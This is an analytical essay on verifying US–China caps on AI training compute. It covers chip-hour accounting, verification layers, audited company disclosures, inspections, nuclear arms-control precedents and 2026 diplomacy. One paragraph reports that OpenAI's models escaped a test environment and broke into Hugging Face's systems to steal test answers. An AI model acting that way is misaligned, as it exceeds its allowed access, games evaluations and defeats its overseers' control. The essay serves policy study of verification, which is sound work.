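The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. Suppose the verifier assumes 40% utilization for all the work at the 10,000-chip site, but the operator has secretly reached 43.2%. Over a year, the extra 3.2 percentage points supply 10^25 FLOP, enough for a forbidden run. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of about 0.3 points would be enough. Baker and colleagues mention that when Meta trained Llama 3, its speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. At 40% utilization that is 0.4 to 0.8 points, so variation of this size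 could hide more than one forbidden run at the larger site.

The verifier could cautiously assume 50% utilization, which good engineers reach in training. An honest operator running at 40% would then be unable to account for a fifth of its chip-hours, or 17.5 million a year. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators become more efficient, perhaps for a fee, since the operators would save money. This would give engineering knowledge to a rival, but they think the payment and the limited room for further gains could ease that concern.

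A second method is to estimate from power readings how many operations the chips performed, then compare the total with the declared work. The verifier has to decide how much repeated calculation to allow. Allowing none, the strictest rule, makes training considerably less efficient but barely affects inference, which doesn't normally repeat work. The bigger problem is that the same reading can fit different amounts of work. In one of Baker and colleagues' examples, a server could have done either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could declare the smaller figure for each server, do the larger one on both, and keep half the work secret. To prevent this, the verifier could insist on assigning each job to the server that does it better.

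The verifier could also credit only the hours in which a chip's power draw or network traffic matched the declared job. This would catch an operator who changes its methods to gain efficiency, but an operator might find a way to fit the job into fewer hours without changing the pattern. The value of e can also be badly wrong without any warning, as in Kimpson's test with faulty reference recordings.

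These methods can check one another, except that the first can't be compared with the strict version of the second for training. The first assumes the most efficient software, which may repeat some calculations, while the strict version of the second assumes no repetition.

AI chips also run non-AI work, such as climate simulations, and those hours need explaining too. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors, designing a separate check for it, or letting inspectors read the code if it isn't sensitive. Moving the work is probably easiest when there is little of it.

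### Four tasks and six layers

The accounts are one part of a framework that Baker and colleagues published in July 2025. It starts by separating declared uses of compute from undeclared ones, and divides each into two tasks:

- check that declared jobs took place as described (e)
- check that those jobs obey the rule
- check that known chips did no large undeclared jobs (D − V and g)
- check that nobody has a large hidden group of chips (L)

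Checking that a declared job obeys a compute cap mostly means adding up its operations. Cankaya and colleagues intend their recording gateway for the first and third tasks only, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking declared sites, does not cover hidden data centers, so neither would reduce L.

Baker and colleagues then describe six "layers" of verification. In principle, each could carry out all four tasks, so if one failed, the others would still cover them.

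| Layer | What it adds | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | The fullest view of what the chip computes | Some versions are on sale, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with declared jobs | Taps could be added to existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chip, with re-running | An independent estimate of total activity | Sensors could be added to existing chips; several technical problems remain |
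| Whistleblower programs | Deliberate reports from staff, including about hidden sites | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips from people who meant to reveal nothing | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Evidence that doesn't need the operator's cooperation | Already exists |

Baker and colleagues treat recognizing training from power readings as only a supplement, because it is too coarse to complete any of the four tasks. They put satellite images and financial audits in the same category.

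The verification layers available now all rely on people. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators regularly send staff to an office that the verifier has secured, so that a whistleblower's visit looks like everyone else's. There, employees could compare the operator's declarations with what they know. Even someone unaware of any violation might notice that a cluster described as idle had been busy all spring. A witness can expose a hidden run, but a verifier can't use witness reports, or their absence, to establish that 99% of a site's chip-hours went to permitted work or to calculate how many remain unaccounted for.

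The technical layers could supply that number, but they aren't ready. The UN Scientific Advisory Board said people could verify the amount and allocation of compute "today or in the near future". That seems about right for the amount at declared sites and optimistic for the allocation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) projected that verification in data centers would be possible within a few years with a serious effort, including a data center that both sides had checked. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that the government coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center.

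*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. Better tools would allow them to reopen. Chips without power are also the easiest to subtract from the chip-hours available for a hidden run.

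Baker and colleagues' framework covers only work that takes thousands of AI chips several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a cap of 10^25 is roughly at the bottom of what the framework covers, and a cap of 10^24 is below it. Baker and colleagues expect methods that observe chips from outside to work best where a fairly small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern.

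### Are the layers independent?

Six layers are less reliable together if a shared cause can make them fail at once. If three layers each miss a violation 20% of the time and fail independently, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. That rises to about 10%, some 13 times as often, if half of each layer's misses come from a shared cause that defeats all three.

Some of the layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" could fail for the same reason. Taps and sensors may both send their evidence to the same trusted cluster, so an operator who rigged the cluster could defeat both. Chips that refuse forbidden work are the main on-chip defense against hidden sites, but they help only after somebody has secured the chip plants and tracked down the older chips. Interviews and whistleblower programs both depend on what employees know and are willing to reveal. A government could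 defeat both, and make spying harder, by using a few carefully chosen people and watching them closely.

Verification layers that rely on people are stronger when more people are involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Meta listed 529 to Llama 3, and these counts leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centers. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of staff needed, which would weaken all of these layers.

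Dependence can also help the verifier, because defeating a technical check takes more accomplices. Suppose ten people know about a hidden run and each has a 1% chance of exposing it in a year. The chance that at least one does is about 10%. If beating the chip's security takes another 50 people, the chance rises to 45%. This is a good reason to combine technical checks with whistleblower programs, but a weaker reason to add a second technical check that relies on the same equipment.

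Nobody has measured how often these layers fail together. Until someone does, it would be safer to assume that the layers together are only somewhat better than the best one alone, and to multiply their miss rates only where a cheater would need separate people, equipment and methods to defeat each layer.

### Audited company disclosures

In November 2026, several researchers proposed similar accounts for AI companies. Under Lifland's plan for regular audited reports, auditors would confirm that the compute they can see is allocated as reported, and make sure that the company isn't using any compute they can't see.

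A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described the procedure in more detail:

1. The company logs every job, with its chip-hours, chip type, owner, code and data, and any further jobs it started.
2. People and AI systems sort the jobs by purpose, mainly to separate research that makes AI more capable from everything else. They convert the chip-hours to a common unit and estimate how much compute was idle.
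3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as something other than capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Larsen and Dean have in mind a rule that limits the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. In the blog version of their work (2026), they estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. Their example company starts with a share of about 66%. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

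Dean and Larsen think a company could cheat their basic procedure too easily for it to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional measures would let auditors limit the error to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to mislead them. The disclosures report shares of a company's total compute, so the 6% probably means six percentage points of that total. A company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%. That is a serious overrun but still far below 66%, so the limit would achieve much of what they want.

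Verifying a cap on single training runs requires much greater precision. At a company with 10,000 chips, 6% of a year's chip-hours would supply 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under a cap of 10^25. With a 6% error, chip-hour accounting could rule out a forbidden run within a year only for fleets of up to about 1,300 H100-equivalents under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 13,000 under 10^25 and 1.3 million under 10^27. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A 6% error would therefore be too large to verify any of the proposed caps at the leading companies, even if every chip had been located.

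The comparison is a little unfair to the proposal, because most of the error might have nothing to do with hidden runs. An auditor might mistake a capabilities experiment for safety research, but the log would still show how many chips the experiment used and which other jobs it started. Purpose hardly matters for a compute cap, and the auditor mainly needs to know that the log is complete and that no group of jobs adds up to a large run. Good logs could therefore support a lower cap than the 6% suggests, though nobody has published an error rate for those two checks alone.

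Idle time would need close attention. Dean and Larsen's example company reports 7% of its compute as idle. At a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, that is about a billion chip-hours a year, enough for 150 runs of 10^25 FLOP. Power meters could confirm that many of those chips were off, but some would be spares that the company keeps switched on in case others fail.

Dean and Larsen also worry about work done on outside compute and about executives who lie. They want companies to make the disclosures where lying carries legal liability, such as in their financial reports. The threat of prosecution might well keep a company honest about its log, but it would not help if the government responsible for prosecuting had ordered the hidden run.

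## What states would have to reveal and accept

Much of the technology for checking declared sites exists to protect secrets. Audit clusters and sealed processors let a verifier check an operator's work without seeing it. An inspector who could read the code and job logs would need very little of this technology. A state that refuses such access has to wait for better technology, and nobody knows how long that will take. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates for hardware that rival states could rely on ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

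### Inspectors in place of instruments

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues for giving up most of the secrecy at leading AI companies. Under its proposed "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading companies. They could enter offices and data centers, question staff, and read code, internal messages and job logs, but they couldn't change anything. Companies already keep most of these records, and inspectors could use AI systems to search them. Inspectors could also check rules that power meters can't verify, such as limits on post-training or on AI systems that do research by themselves.

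This would probably work well against a company acting alone, because it would be hard to keep all trace of a month-long run on 10,000 H100s out of schedules, budgets and conversations. It would work less well against a state, which could order a company to keep a second set of logs. Inventing a month of consistent records is harder than replaying old sensor readings, but nobody has tested whether inspectors would notice the forgery. Inspectors would also miss a run at a covert data center. To find such sites, AI Frontiers relies on chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data, which leave large gaps for chips already sold.

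AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would see trade secrets, but argues that rivals can already steal them by hacking companies or bribing employees. This is plausible for algorithms, since researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, but less convincing for customer data or military work. Inspectors would also get a complete, organized record rather than the fragments a spy gets.

### What each kind of access gives away

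| Access a state allows | What a rival could learn | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing new | Use satellite images, customs records, informants and spies |
| A register of sites and visits to count chips | Site locations and total computing power, including any military sites on the register | Count chips, watch doors, confirm that machines are off |
| Instruments outside the chips | When a site is busy and roughly what kind of work it does | Limit links between pods, look for training in power readings |
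| Sealed checks of the work itself | Only a verdict if the equipment is secure; weights, algorithms and customer data if it isn't | Re-run samples, check memory, count operations |
| Reading code and logs | Algorithms and research plans, and possibly weights and customer data | Record baselines, follow a run from start to finish |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal other strategic information, and the register of data centers could serve as a list of targets in a war. The board suggests that rivals could jointly build and guard neutral data centers for their most sensitive work. That might suit safety tests or re-running, but a state is unlikely to move its military computing into a building it shares with its rival.

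Military sites are the hardest case because a state may refuse any access to them. The parties could exempt some chips, but not many. In the running example, about 800 H100s could reach the cap of 10^25 FLOP in a year, so the exemption would have to be smaller than that. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, it could be almost 80,000 H100s. For larger military sites, slow links between pods may be the best compromise because checking them reveals little.

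A state also can't be sure how much it is giving away. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that better AI analysis helps a verifier detect violations but also infer things it was never meant to know. A government that allows power meters in 2027 would have to guess what a rival's AI could extract from the recordings in 2030. Daley's main claim is that such problems make each other worse. If a state limits what it reveals, more uncertainty remains, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks.

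### What inspectors could do at once

Inspectors could start counting chips, watching doors and confirming that machines are off with existing technology, and none of this exposes code. But if these were the only measures, very few chips could stay in use. A party with a million H100-equivalents would have to switch off all but about 800 to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP within a year. At the $1.80 per H100-hour used earlier, the idle chips would rent for about $43 million a day.

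That cost gives a state a reason to accept more access. It could switch off the chips it most wants to keep private, let inspectors read the logs at commercial sites, and bring more chips back into use as engineers install link limits. According to AI Frontiers, human inspectors could sustain a slowdown for many years while better tools are developed. That seems possible at the declared sites if both governments could tolerate foreign inspectors reading their leading companies' messages for that long.

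### Precedents from arms control

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions from far away but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments, not technical calculations, about how much doubt to accept given the risk of espionage. If 50 ambiguous tremors occurred in a year and one was a test, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance, though real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors.

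Talks on a complete nuclear test ban failed in 1963, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections to verify. A similar compromise on AI might cover only very large sites that satellites can see, which would suit a cap of 10^27 FLOP much better than one of 10^25. Training may be harder to detect than underground tests, though, because a run in a hidden building may produce no signal that foreign instruments can pick up, while an underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries.

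The later Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 was more like a compute cap, because it allowed underground tests but limited each one to 150 kilotons. For years the two sides disagreed about how to measure them. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country exploded a bomb at its own test site while the other's scientists measured it there. The American method measured the size of the explosion by how quickly the shock wave crushed and shortened a cable buried near the bomb. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping progress on arms control. The treaty took effect in 1990 with new rules for verification.

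Two governments could test their monitoring instruments on a pair of data centers, with each government running a known job while the other tries to measure it. This would show whether the instruments work and what sensitive information they leak before anyone has to rely on them. But training would be harder to monitor than a bomb test, which happens once and in one place, because an operator could spread a training run over 20 sites or pause it during an inspection.

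The closest precedent for monitoring a site's exits is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, but a plant at Votkinsk went on making a permitted missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors lived near the plant for 13 years and watched its gates day and night. They measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and could X-ray some of the cargo. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah in the same way. Neither side had to enter the other's production halls. Gate checks would suit chip factories, where inspectors need to know how many chips leave. They would be less useful at a data center, because a model's weights can leave through a cable.

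AI Frontiers also cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Inspectors could largely tell from those counts whether a side was within its limit, but a count of chips shows only how much training a site could run, not whether it exceeded the cap.

Panda and McKeon (2026) warn in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who work on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear material stays civilian, while arms control lets states check each other's promises. An American-Chinese cap would need something like both, because each government would have to police its own companies and then convince its rival that it had done so. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and expect the same for AI.

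According to Daley, some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that neither could escape the other's weapons. But a country that believes a lead in AI could become permanent has much less reason to accept limits or even to let a rival watch. Daley therefore considers a weaker agreement, in which large runs stay legal but states must declare them in advance and allow monitoring. This reduces the incentive to cheat, but the verifier still has to find undeclared runs.

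### Where governments and companies stand

On July 28, 2026, a group of 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter.

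*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies want the option to slow down later, with outside verification that everyone else is slowing down too. The letter it covers doesn't ask anyone to slow down now or propose a compute cap. It followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test.

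The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to talk, but they have not agreed to limit training. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents at a summit in Washington in September. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the two sides expected to compare methods of testing models before release. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the agreement isn't arms control because it has no means of verification or enforcement.

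The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. But they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Such restrictions may slow Chinese AI, but they also push China toward smuggled and domestically made chips, which are harder to count. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

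China's support for safety cooperation is easier to establish than its view of inspections. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes China's AI regulations as the world's most extensive, with mandatory registration and testing of models. The government is therefore used to examining its own developers, but that is weak evidence of whether it would let Americans examine them.

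In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that could verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and China, so the signatories couldn't verify a global cap by themselves.

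The latest American step is domestic. On December 4, *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on a White House announcement, said that AI companies had agreed to set minimum oversight standards by January 31, 2027, and to hire an outside auditor to verify the safety of their models. A safety audit would not necessarily count chip-hours, but it could give companies some practice in opening their records to outsiders.

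### The case against

Some critics think no such agreement could work. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI-designed biological weapons, a narrower problem, "disconnected from reality". Others argue that China could defeat any monitoring of its chips, for example by faking workloads or extracting the chips' secret keys. The tests so far give them some support, since nobody has shown that a full system of checks can withstand a determined state. By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, say that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Much of this disagreement probably depends on how low the cap is.

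Another objection is that verification would give governments too much control over computing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that tightly controlling AI would mean abandoning American values. The worry is reasonable for the draft treaty, which sets a 16-chip limit and bans some research, but a higher cap would affect far fewer people. Even under a higher cap, governments could keep the monitoring tools after their original purpose had ended, because they might find other uses for information about what every large data center is doing.

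The most influential objection in Washington is that limits would help China. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. A verified agreement is meant to address this by binding both sides, but the burden would be unequal. The United States has far more AI chips, so it would give up more computing, and its companies may have more secrets to lose to inspectors. Critics also suspect the big companies of wanting rules that keep out smaller competitors. Those companies may well benefit, but whether the checks would work is a separate question.

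American voters may be more willing than their government to accept verification. In an AP-NORC poll cited in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, though the question didn't mention foreign inspectors.

### After an alarm

When few sites cheat, most alarms come from honest sites, so a single alarm isn't proof. Suppose a flagged site has a 9% chance of being guilty. If a separate check that flags 95% of cheating sites and 1% of honest ones also flags it, the chance rises to 90%. A flag from a third check of the same accuracy raises it to 99.9%. This works only if the checks don't make mistakes for the same reasons. A sensible agreement would allow questions after one alarm and a visit after two, and would reserve penalties for stronger evidence.

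Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. They also need a rule for refused inspections. Panda notes that under IAEA safeguards, failing to submit to inspection is a form of noncompliance. A similar rule would spare the verifier from proving that a prohibited run took place at a site it could not enter. A compliant state may still have military secrets at the site, so Daley's model includes "managed access", in which inspectors typically see enough to determine compliance while the host conceals the rest.

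Most false alarms will have ordinary causes, such as a software update or a mislabelled job. Engineers from both sides could settle them in private, as long as the operator must preserve its logs and data from the moment of the alarm. American and Soviet officials used a similar process from 1972, when they began raising complaints about arms agreements in a confidential commission. But it could be slow. American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow didn't admit the violation until 1989. The new American-Chinese incident channel isn't ready to handle these alarms. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

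Unlike the radar, which stayed where it was while diplomats argued about it, a training run can finish before governments decide how to respond. In the running example, a forbidden run takes 29 days. If the verifier notices it after three days, the operator has a week to explain, inspectors need five days to get in and look around, and governments take another week to decide, the run will be three-quarters finished by the time they decide on day 22. With 8-bit numbers, it would have ended a week before that decision.

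The parties can shorten these steps or keep every group of unverified chips too small to finish first. The table shows the largest group they could tolerate under the running example's assumptions. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve every figure.

| Time from the start of a run to an effective response | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4,100 H100s | 41,000 H100s | 4.1 million H100s |
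| 30 days | 960 | 9,600 | 960,000 |
| 90 days | 320 | 3,200 | 320,000 |

The IAEA reasons in a similar way. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity and aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could turn it into part of a bomb in weeks. Physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls every year, so the parties would have to keep revising the table.

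If the response comes too late, the violator will already have the model, and no inspector can confirm that it has deleted every copy. The other parties could cut off its supply of chips, demand that it switch off some of its existing chips, or impose sanctions. AI Frontiers also suggests sabotaging chip suppliers or launching cyberattacks on training runs if a country refuses inspections. Such attacks would be very dangerous if the suspicion were wrong, and they would make every host more nervous about what inspectors were learning.

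The injured party could also abandon the cap and catch up. A million H100-equivalents working together could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours, although preparing the run would take longer. The threat of quick retaliation might deter a state from cheating to get ahead, but it would not reduce the danger from the forbidden model itself, and carrying out the threat would create a second such model.
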